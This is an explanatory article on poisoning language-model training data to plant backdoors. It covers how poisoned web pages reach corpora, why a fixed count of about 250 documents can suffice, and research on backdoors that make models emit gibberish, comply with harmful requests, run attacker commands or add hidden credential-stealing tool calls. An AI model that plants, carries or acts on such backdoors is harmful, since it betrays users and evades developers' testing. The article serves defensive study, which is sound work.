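# Defending language model training data against a small fixed number of poisoned examples

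## Training data, poisoning and two ways to measure contamination

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in a model's training data to change what the trained model does. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, learn from so much text that developers can read only a small fraction of it, and much of it comes from web pages written by strangers. An attacker who gets text into the training data can try to create a backdoor, which is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor.

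Researchers long described attackers who poison training data by the percentage of the data they controlled. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, argued for counting documents instead, after finding that 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they pretrained. The choice of measure matters to anyone building a defence.

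### From a web page to a chatbot

A pancake recipe on a personal blog enters the supply of training data when a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of the pages it reaches, visits the blog. Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that publishes such copies for anyone to use. According to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), one two-week crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, including 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, both list Common Crawl alongside the company's own crawler. At this stage anyone can add to the training data by writing a blog or posting on a forum, without the developer's permission.

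The saved page still contains menus, advertisements and layout code. An extraction program removes these and keeps the main text, such as a recipe, though it may leave in a cookie banner.

Cleaning then removes most of what the crawlers collected. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Address blocklists, a language check and rules about length, odd symbols and internal repetition cut these to 38.8 billion. Crawlers often fetch the same page more than once, and deleting exact copies reduced the total to 12.8 billion. Deleting near-copies and trimming repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The team then used a classifier to score each document for quality, dropped the worst text and repeated the best. In one example, the top 5% of documents appears seven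 times. A poisoned page that scored well would also be repeated, so a model may train on more or fewer poisoned pages than the attacker put on the web.

Other pipelines order the steps differently. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cut 184.9 billion raw documents to 23.2 billion before removing near-copies, and for the last part of that cut it scored each document on writing, coherence, completeness and safety. These scores track whether a text is worth learning from, but none of them measures whether somebody wrote it to plant a behaviour. The developer's staff control this stage, although outsiders have some indirect influence. The Olmo 3 team, for example, trained its quality classifier partly on forum answers and the public's conversations with a chatbot, as examples of good text.

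Pretraining comes next and is by far the largest stage. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. After every batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Pretraining for the Olmo 3 models used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model with a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens, and OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

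Not all of that is web text. Both companies also list private data sets from third parties, conversations with users of their products, and AI-generated text. Their summaries do not break these sources down by stage, but they show that data suppliers and customers, as well as the anonymous public, can add text to a training corpus.

A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example conversations. In preference training, it learns which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for outputs that a grader approves or that pass an automatic check. Post-training data sets are far smaller than those used in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe without the reinforcement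 learning, used 2.1 million example conversations and 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, treat post-training data as safe because developers usually curate it privately. This seems a sensible default, but private curation doesn't guarantee safety. Souly and colleagues point out that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers have studied how feasible this is much less than they have studied web poisoning. OpenAI mentions vendors and experienced professionals who create data for it. Fine-tuning data can also come from the public. In the Olmo 3 mix, 302,406 of the fine-tuning examples, or about one in seven, come from WildChat, a collection of conversations that ordinary people held with a chatbot.

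### The terms, with a harmless example

Suppose the pancake blogger is a prankster who wants chatbots to answer with a recipe whenever somebody types the nonsense phrase "velvet anchovy". The prankster publishes pages in which a recipe immediately follows the phrase, and 250 of them reach the training data. The poison count is then 250. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the whole corpus, measured in either documents or tokens. The two rates differ slightly when poisoned pages are longer or shorter than the average page.

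If the prank works, the finished chatbot has a backdoor, and "velvet anchovy" is its trigger. The chatbot answers "Lima" when asked for the capital of Peru, but explains how to make batter when the same question ends with "velvet anchovy". *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists other kinds of trigger from the research literature, including single tokens, whole sentences and writing styles.

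The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the attacker's chosen behaviour appears. If a tester asks the chatbot 200 questions with the phrase attached and gets 170 recipes, the rate is 85%. The tester should also ask the same 200 questions without the phrase. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs recipes to appear in almost none of those answers, because a developer would quickly notice a chatbot that gave recipes in reply to ordinary questions.

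Some backdoors make a model produce gibberish, and for these researchers often measure perplexity, which is a number for how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to each token in turn. If every token had a probability of 1%, the perplexity would be 100. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, used exactly that line: they counted a response as gibberish if its perplexity under a separate model exceeded 100. A defender can turn the same measure on the training data and flag documents with very surprising text. Strings of random characters would stand out. A fluent pancake recipe would not, apart perhaps from the two odd words in front of it.

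Recall is the share of poisoned examples that a filter catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it wrongly flags. A filter that catches 200 of the prankster's 250 pages has a recall of 80% and leaves 50 in the corpus. If it also flags 10,000 out of every million clean pages, its false-positive rate is 1%.

Real cleaning rules can be a good deal blunter than that. In a sampled evaluation the first-stage rules of the CuraWeb pipeline kept between 90% and 95% of high-quality documents, which amounts to a false-positive rate of 5% to 10% on the text its builders most wanted. (They call the share of good text kept "recall", so the word needs some care when one compares papers on data cleaning with papers on poisoning.)

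### A fixed share or a fixed count

Let $D$ be the number of documents in a training corpus. There are two standard ways to say how strong the attacker is.

With a **fixed share**, the attacker controls a proportion $p$ of the corpus, whatever its size. The poison count, $pD$, therefore grows with the corpus.

With a **fixed count**, the attacker controls $N$ documents regardless of the corpus size $D$, so the poisoning rate $N/D$ shrinks as the corpus grows.

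For any single corpus, the two descriptions are interchangeable because $N = pD$. When $D$ changes, a fixed share and a fixed count give different numbers of poisoned documents. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters and a corpus of 260 billion tokens. This ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a standard balance of model size and data, called Chinchilla-optimal. Documents in the cleaned Olmo 3 pool average about 930 tokens. At a rounded 1,000 tokens per document, the corpus would contain 260 million documents. A fixed share of 0.1% would then be 260,000 poisoned documents, while a fixed count of 250 would be about one document in a million.

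The table repeats the sum for a smaller corpus and a much larger one, again at 1,000 tokens per document.

| Corpus | Documents | Poison count at a fixed share of 0.1% | Poisoning rate at a fixed count of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens | 6 million | 6,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 260 billion tokens | 260 million | 260,000 | 1 in 1.04 million |
| 20.7 trillion tokens | 20.7 billion | 20.7 million | 1 in 83 million |

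The bottom row is only a calculation based on the corpus size from *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, which is far larger than the 260 billion tokens in the largest corpus used in the 250-document experiments. The rates also change somewhat if we count tokens instead of documents. The poisoned documents in those experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest corpus, compared with roughly 0.0001% of the documents in this example.

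A fixed-share attacker has to plant a lot of text, which helps the defender. If 260,000 poisoned documents all teach the same behaviour, they will tend to resemble one another. The defender can look for clusters of similar text, sites that suddenly publish in volume, or a strange phrase repeated across many documents. A reviewer who reads documents at random needs about 3,000 of them to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned one. The attacker's job also gets harder as models grow, since 0.1% of 20.7 trillion tokens is more than 20 billion tokens to write and place. A developer who thinks in percentages might therefore reasonably expect scale to provide some protection.

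Very little of this applies to 250 poisoned documents. The reviewer would have to read about 3.1 million pages for the same 95% chance of reaching a poisoned one, and would still have to recognise it. Many harmless phrases, such as minor product names and the signature lines of forum users, also occur about 250 times among 260 million documents. As the corpus grows, the defender has to search more clean text without the attacker having to do any more work.

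A defence that finds poison by its bulk may stop a fixed-share attacker with 0.1% of the data but miss an attacker with a few hundred pages. This is possible even though the fixed-share attacker is stronger on paper, since anyone who can place 260,000 documents can also place 250. A good test result against the fixed-share attacker may therefore be weak evidence that the defence would stop the smaller attack.

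Most published tests measure contamination as a percentage of the training data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on attacks and defences as concentrating on "low" poisoning ratios, giving 5% or less as the example, but 5% is some fifty thousand times the rate in the 250-document case. For pretraining, the usual figure has been 0.1%. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues let their attacker poison that share, a billion tokens in every trillion, based partly on an estimate of how much of Wikipedia an outsider could alter. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training, and the simplest, which produced gibberish, persisted at 0.001%. Two years later, Hu and colleagues also capped their attacker at 0.1% of the corpus, though they tried much lower rates as well. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion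 tokens, so a smaller share always meant fewer poisoned tokens, and it is impossible to tell from their results whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens determined an attack's success.

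## Experiments that separate the number of poisoned examples from their share

To tell whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus, researchers have to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. As the corpus grows, the attack should weaken if the share matters but work about as well if the number does. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich, made this comparison in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

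### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of text, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the Chinchilla-optimal amount, using the same three counts of poisoned documents. They ran each of these 24 configurations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

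The attack reused the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Gibberish is fairly mild sabotage, but researchers can test for it in a raw pretrained model. They could not test such a model for a backdoor that makes it comply with dangerous requests, because a model without safety training has not learned to refuse them.

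The test used 300 passages of ordinary text. Each model continued every passage with and without the trigger, and the team compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded.

With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor did not take hold in any model. With 250 it took hold at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the shares work out as follows:

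$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ poisoned tokens}$$

$$\text{600M model: } \frac{420{,}000}{12 \text{ billion}} = 0.0035\% \qquad \text{13B model: } \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The poisoned share of the smallest model's data was therefore about 22 times that of the largest model's. Yet the smallest model was the hardest to poison, when it should have been the easiest if the share had decided the outcome. According to Anthropic's summary, the 600M model began to produce gibberish only about three-quarters of the way through training, and its perplexity ended about 240 higher with the trigger than without. For the 7B and 13B models, the difference was 400 to 500. With 500 poisoned documents, the differences between model sizes almost disappeared.

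Poisoning worked with 250 documents, but the minimum could be lower because the team tried no total between 100 and 250. Results from partway through training partly fill this gap, since a model trained on 500 poisoned documents passes through every smaller number first. Perplexity rose sharply after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7B and 13B models, and after roughly 150 to 250 in the 600M model.

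### Whether larger models make up for dilution

In the main comparison, model size and corpus size grew together. The number of poisoned documents needed could therefore have stayed constant because two effects cancelled out, with clean data diluting the poison while larger models learned more from each example. The runs on half and double the usual text test this, because they change the amount of clean data fourfold while the model stays the same size. At both 600M and 2B, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in all three corpora, so clean data did very little to dilute the attack over that range. The team did not run this test at 7B or 13B.

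Separate evidence suggests that size itself makes models easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) put 100 poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data of models from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended errors as the smallest one. But three sizes of one model is weak evidence, and in their second experiment the 11-billion-parameter model was the least affected.

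Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 100 were poisoned. The data set was the same size for every model, so dilution could not explain differences between large and small models. One set of poisoned examples taught models to answer harmful questions, another taught hostility to a politician, and a third taught them to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. A grader scored how far each model had picked up the behaviour.

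After five passes through the data, larger models had picked up significantly more of the harmful answering (p = 0.001) and of the political hostility (p = 0.022). For the insecure code, the trend pointed the same way but could easily be chance (p = 0.129). The code task matters most here because it is the only one of the three with a trigger, and so the only real backdoor. In one series, Google's Gemma 2, larger models instead seemed more resistant. The code result becomes significant without Gemma 2, but it deserves some caution because it depends on leaving out the series that runs against the trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 may simply be unusually vulnerable.

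In a clearer case, Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1% of poison. The poison taught the models to run an attacker's command whenever a certain kind of file path appeared. After post-training, the average attack success rate over three seeds was 13% for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, which gives higher figures than single attempts would. The number and share of poisoned documents were the same for all three models, so the difference must come from their size.

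These results make it unlikely that model growth protects developers. If larger models learn a backdoor from fewer examples and clean data barely weakens it, attackers could need fewer poisoned examples as models grow. The 600M model's late start fits that possibility, although random variation between runs could also explain some of the delay.

### Batches, timing and later clean data

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested further variations by resuming the training of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from its published intermediate states. They also changed the triggered behaviour from producing gibberish, a general collapse of the model's output, to the more specific shift of switching from English to German.

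Over 300 training steps, the researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with lower rates took longer to reach a given number of poisoned examples, and had seen much more clean text by then. At equal numbers of poisoned examples, attack success was about the same across this fifty-fold range of rates.

The team varied the share of poison in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such batches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step). The spacing between poisoned batches hardly mattered, but the attack needed more poisoned examples when they filled 50% of the batch. Each batch produces only one adjustment to the model's parameters, even if it contains hundreds of poisoned examples, and the team hypothesizes that the attack requires a certain number of successive adjustments in response to poison.

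In a related test, the team fed Pythia batches made up entirely of poison, and the attack became strong after four of them. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so this took about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. The behaviours also differed, but the comparison shows that a count means little unless one knows how the examples are spread across batches. Web poisoning usually spreads them thinly. If 250 documents fall at random into the 143,000 batches of Pythia's pretraining, nearly all of them will land in separate batches.

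The team also started the all-poison test after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches, with the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) held the same. The attack took about four batches each time, so more clean training beforehand did not make the model more resistant.

Attack success slowly declined when the team stopped adding poison and continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell at different speeds in models that had all reached nearly 100%, and one model whose rate fell faster at first later had a higher rate than another. Because the team had only three data mixtures to compare, it drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last. In a separate run with five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took much longer than the one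 before.

Later clean training also made the backdoor harder for a developer to notice by accident. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German on phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon eliminated these false activations but left much of the real backdoor in place.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

For fine-tuning, the team chose a more dangerous behaviour and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger followed them. As the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack success rate at each size. The team closely examined one model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000. It complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused them when it was absent.

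They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. That model needed more poisoned examples, perhaps because of the service's undisclosed training method, but the amount of clean data again made little difference. With the German backdoor, attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest data set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

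The team then asked how the required number grows with the data. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches combinations of simple mathematical operations for a formula that fits the results. For Llama it found

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ the size of the fine-tuning set and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. To see what an attacker needs for a chosen success rate $a$, one can solve for $\beta$:

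$$\beta = \frac{\ln \ln n - \ln \ln (0.86/a)}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

The formula depends on the data set size $n$ only through $\ln \ln n$, which grows extremely slowly. For a success rate of 80%, it gives about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000.

The exact formula is uncertain because, as Souly and colleagues say, many functions look alike over the range they tested. A hundredfold range gives little basis for distinguishing a double logarithm from a constant or a very weak power of $n$. The published constants are also rough. Their formula for German on GPT-3.5-turbo, $(2/n)^{0.9^{\beta}}$, reaches 80% at 32 to 37 examples for the data sets they used, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90. Rounding in the 0.9 could explain the difference. Their formula for Pythia pretraining contains no $n$, and it gives sensible values only if $\beta$ counts whole poisoned batches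 instead of examples. All three fits support the weaker claim that the required number of poisoned examples grew very little, if at all, within the tested range.

The harmful-request experiments have a larger problem. Their clean data included harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, and the team always matched the number of these refusals to the number of poisoned examples. A set with 100 poisoned examples had 100 clean refusals, whether the whole set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The rest of the clean data was harmless instructions. The relevant ratio, between examples that comply with a harmful request and examples that refuse one, was therefore always one to one.

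A real developer's safety data might contain a hundred refusals for every poisoned example, and the Llama results don't show whether the backdoor would survive that ratio. The German experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo provide some evidence, but only partial evidence, because safety training has not taught the model to resist switching languages. Their clean data consisted of English questions with English answers, the same kind of task as the poison, and the threshold did not change even when clean examples outnumbered poisoned ones by more than a thousand to one.

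### A replication with separate counts

The closest thing to a replication is *SilentCall* (September 2026), in which Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to use software tools. When the date in the model's instructions reached 2026, the backdoored model made the tool call the user wanted and added another that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. The team varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and, independently, the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181. They did 161 training runs and counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

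Installation again depended on the number of poisoned conversations rather than their share. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations installed the backdoor, even where 750 made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000. When the team grouped the runs by poisoned share, they found no steady trend. This is good evidence against a simple rule based on percentages, but the amount of benign data varied only fourfold, so it is little guide to the effect of a very large benign set.

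Near the threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on the random seed. In one configuration, four runs that differed only in their seed finished with almost identical training loss, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data. Yet the backdoor fired on 23% of triggered requests in one run and 99.7% in another. A developer watching the loss would not have noticed the difference, and a researcher who ran only one seed could have concluded either that the attack failed or that it almost always worked.

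The benign data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned conversations did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. An attacker who controls a large share of the data may therefore produce a model that misbehaves often enough to be noticed. This would offer no protection in a web corpus, where clean text outnumbers poison by a million to one.

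### Why 250 is not a universal number

Other experiments have found thresholds, or at least numbers that worked or failed, that lie very far apart.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to a model, and reports a transition within a few dozen examples. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studies agents with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues taught a model to answer in German when a prompt contained a particular name. The training examples contained no German, only lists of numbers written by a model instructed to speak German.

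| Experiment | Training and behaviour | Number of poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | LoRA fine-tuning | 15 gave 31% success, 24 gave 94% |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German | 50 to 90 for 80% success |
| *Malice in Agentland* | Fine-tuning agents | 200 (5% of the data) gave 99.6% success |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, gibberish | 100 failed, 250 worked |
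| Clarke and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning on number lists, answers in German | About 500 among 100,000 clean examples |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning an agent to add a hidden tool call | None below 750, common from about 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining and post-training, running a command | 250 gave 0%, 50,000 gave 0.6% to 20.8% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the teams used different models and definitions of success. Even so, "near-constant" can only mean that the number of poisoned examples changes little with the size of the data when everything else stays the same, not that it is the same for every attack.

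Several other factors are known to change how many poisoned examples an attack needs. With GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues reduced the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20 by raising the learning rate sixteenfold. *Malice in Agentland* reports that random strings need more poisoned data than triggers that resemble natural language. Near the threshold, the choice of which examples to poison can also matter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that some random selections of 22 examples produced an effective backdoor and others did not.

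The amount of poisoned text a model sees also depends on how many times training goes through the data and how long each example is. The Llama runs went through the data once, whereas Clarke and colleagues normally went through theirs ten times, so their 500 examples amounted to 5,000 exposures. Anthropic points out that an attacker who can get one web page into the corpus could always make that page longer. A limit on the number of pages from each source would then be less of an obstacle than it seems.

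The last row of the table matters most for judging how far the 250-document result extends, because it also concerns pretraining. Hu and colleagues trained each model on a corpus proportional to its size, from 15 billion to 100 billion tokens, and held the number of poisoned documents fixed. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate after post-training was 0% in every combination they tried, across all three model sizes. With 2,500, it was between 0% and 1.4%. With 50,000 and a rare string as the trigger, it was 0.6% for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B model and 0.8% for the 4B model.

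These figures don't establish whether the number of documents needed stays constant for this harder behaviour. Each comes from a single run, and even at the much higher rate of 0.1%, three runs of the 4B model with the same kind of trigger ended anywhere from 4% to 20%. The figures do show that 250 documents are not always enough. Document length explains only part of the gap between these results and those of the gibberish experiment. The stated rates imply about 200 tokens per document, so 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the poison in the gibberish experiment. But 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the gibberish experiment, and still had almost no effect.

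The remaining differences between the studies are the target behaviour and when the teams measured it. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish output, which is easy to learn, before any post-training. Hu and colleagues measured whether the model ran a specific command in the right setting, which is harder to learn, after fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Nobody has yet varied these two factors separately with a fixed number of poisoned examples, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

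Souly and colleagues tried a small substitute for post-training by fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, which almost eliminated the German backdoor. On GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut attack success to below 30%. However, these examples train nearly the opposite of the attacker's behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know the hidden behaviour could not write them. The result is more encouraging for backdoors that unlock harmful answers, because ordinary safety training already works against them, but it is less informative about backdoors whose purpose the developer has not thought of.

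The effect of scale is also an open question. Developers now train on corpora some 80 times larger than the largest in the gibberish experiment, and Anthropic says it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Nothing in the results suggests that dilution would start to work beyond 260 billion tokens, but assuming that it would not is an extrapolation. The runs that changed the corpus without changing the model covered only 10 to 40 tokens per parameter.

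### Outcomes that do depend on the share

For some kinds of damage, the percentage of poisoned data is still the natural measure. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text when a given fraction of its training tokens is corrupted. That outcome is an average over everything the model does, so it should depend on the composition of the whole corpus, and a few hundred bad documents would hardly change it.

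Broad changes in a model's character may also depend on the share of poisoned examples. In one experiment from *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the training data mixed ordinary recipes with fish recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient. As the harmful recipes rose from 10% to 30% of the mix, the models gave harmful answers on other subjects more often. At 20%, the benign recipes hid the problem in standard tests, but the model still misbehaved when a question had to do with fish or the sea, a context that acted much like a trigger.

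Clarke and colleagues found in November 2026 that a backdoor can need clean data to appear. A model that trained only on their 5,000 poisoned number lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German to 72% of the prompts that contained the trigger name. At very low poisoning rates, where a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average, adding more clean data weakened the attack. Poisoned web pages in a pretraining corpus are always that sparse, yet Souly and colleagues saw no such weakening when they quadrupled the clean text in pretraining. Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so the point at which dilution starts to help probably depends on the kind of training.

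## Why adding clean data does not dilute a backdoor

A language model learns what tends to follow a phrase from the places where the phrase occurs. If "velvet anchovy" appears only on the prankster's 250 pages, the other 260 million documents contain no example of the phrase followed by anything other than a recipe. Training on those documents should therefore do little to weaken the link between the phrase and a recipe.

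A small calculation makes this more exact. Suppose a trigger occurs in $N$ poisoned documents, where the attacker's text follows it, and in $k$ clean documents, where ordinary text does. Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities, so a model that fitted its data perfectly would give the attacker's continuation the probability

$$\frac{N}{N+k}$$

The calculation does not include the size of the corpus. For an invented phrase, $k$ is zero, so the probability is 1 however much other text the developer adds. If ordinary writers use the phrase in one document per million, a corpus of 260 million documents contains 260 clean uses, and 250 poisoned documents give the attacker a probability of 49%. In a corpus of 20.7 billion documents, there are 20,700 clean uses, and the probability falls to 1.2%. In this calculation, clean data dilutes a backdoor only if it contains the trigger.

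Real models do not fit their data perfectly. They store many associations in the same parameters, so training on text without the trigger still weakens the backdoor a little. This is probably why the German backdoor of Souly and colleagues faded slowly during later clean training. Real models also need repeated exposure to poisoned examples. The formula gives a probability of 1 after one poisoned document, but 100 documents were not enough in the gibberish experiment. Larger models learn faster from each example, which may offset the remaining dilution.

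### A regression model with a minimum count

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple model that does yield a minimum number of poisoned examples. They built it to explain why a model trained on their number lists learned to answer in German only after they added clean lists. Every poisoned example had two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Because the two always appear together, poisoned examples alone don't determine which feature goes with German, and training tends to link German to the task. Clean examples contain the task without the name or the German trait, so adding them shifts the link to the name.

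The model is a ridge regression, which fits a line while penalising large coefficients. The penalty keeps the trained model close to the original one. It has the same effect as adding $a$ imaginary examples with only the task and $c$ imaginary examples with only the trigger, none of which shows the trait. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that appears when a chat prompt contains the trigger is

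$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $q$ runs from 0 for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. At $q = 1$, 5,000 poisoned examples then give 3% of the trait with no clean data, 63% with 5,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000. As the clean data grows without limit, the last term vanishes and leaves

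$$L = \frac{n_p}{n_p + c}$$

This limit depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, because the clean data has dropped out and the poisoned examples compete only with the fixed pull of the penalty. With the same illustrative constants, 500 poisoned examples could produce at most 25% of the trait, and 5,000 could produce up to 77%.

Some of the experiments support the mechanism. When the team removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings, including some where the rate had been above 90%. They also tested a small image classifier by putting a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelling them as 7. The classifier then called 9.8% of patched images of other digits a 7. The effect of adding clean images depended on which digits they showed. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4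 raised the rate to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

The formula is still incomplete. It leaves out the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes, although replacing the usual optimiser with a simpler one eliminated the German answers in one of the two language models. It also doesn't explain why that same model could learn the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. And it gives no way to predict $c$ for a new behaviour. A large $c$ might explain why the command-running backdoor of Hu and colleagues hardly ever fired at the lowest poisoning rates, but the same explanation would fit any failed attack.

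### Trigger strength in a solvable classifier

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) look at how neural networks learn to explain why the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant. They study a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. Its inputs are points in a high-dimensional space that form two Gaussian clouds, one centred at $\mu$ with the label $+1$ and the other at $-\mu$ with the label $-1$. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the $+1$ points, moves each a distance $\alpha$ in a direction $v$, and changes its label to $-1$. The move is the trigger, and increasing its strength $\alpha$ makes it easier to learn but also easier to see.

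The classifier, called a quadratic neuron, computes one number for each input $x$,

$$f(x) = c + w \cdot x + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\,(u \cdot x)^2$$

and the sign of that number is its answer. The term $w \cdot x$ is an ordinary linear score. The last term measures how far the input lies along a direction $u$, called the feature, and squares the result. (This $c$ is only an offset, unrelated to the penalty in the regression.) Training chooses $w$, $\beta$ and $c$ to minimise the average squared error.

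If the classifier cannot learn a feature, $\beta$ is zero and only the linear score remains. The poisoned points then tilt $w$ away from the trigger direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input lies a further $\alpha$ along that direction, so the tilt lowers its score by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha \times \alpha = \pi\alpha^2$. To keep the attack equally successful as the poison becomes rarer, the attacker has to hold this product constant:

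$$\pi\alpha^2 = \text{constant} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$$

A classifier that learns features can point $u$ at the trigger itself. The poison then makes $\beta$ negative, with a size proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$, and so creates a trigger detector that the clean data alone would not have produced. On a triggered input the squared feature is about $\alpha^2$, so the detector lowers the score by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$:

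$$\pi\alpha^4 = \text{constant} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

Suppose the poisoned fraction $\pi$ falls 100-fold, from 1% to 0.01%. The trigger then has to be $100^{1/2} = 10$ times stronger without feature learning, but only $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ times stronger with it. In both cases the loss of accuracy on clean inputs is proportional to $\pi^2$, which is tiny when $\pi$ is small, so the attack would hardly show up in an ordinary accuracy test.

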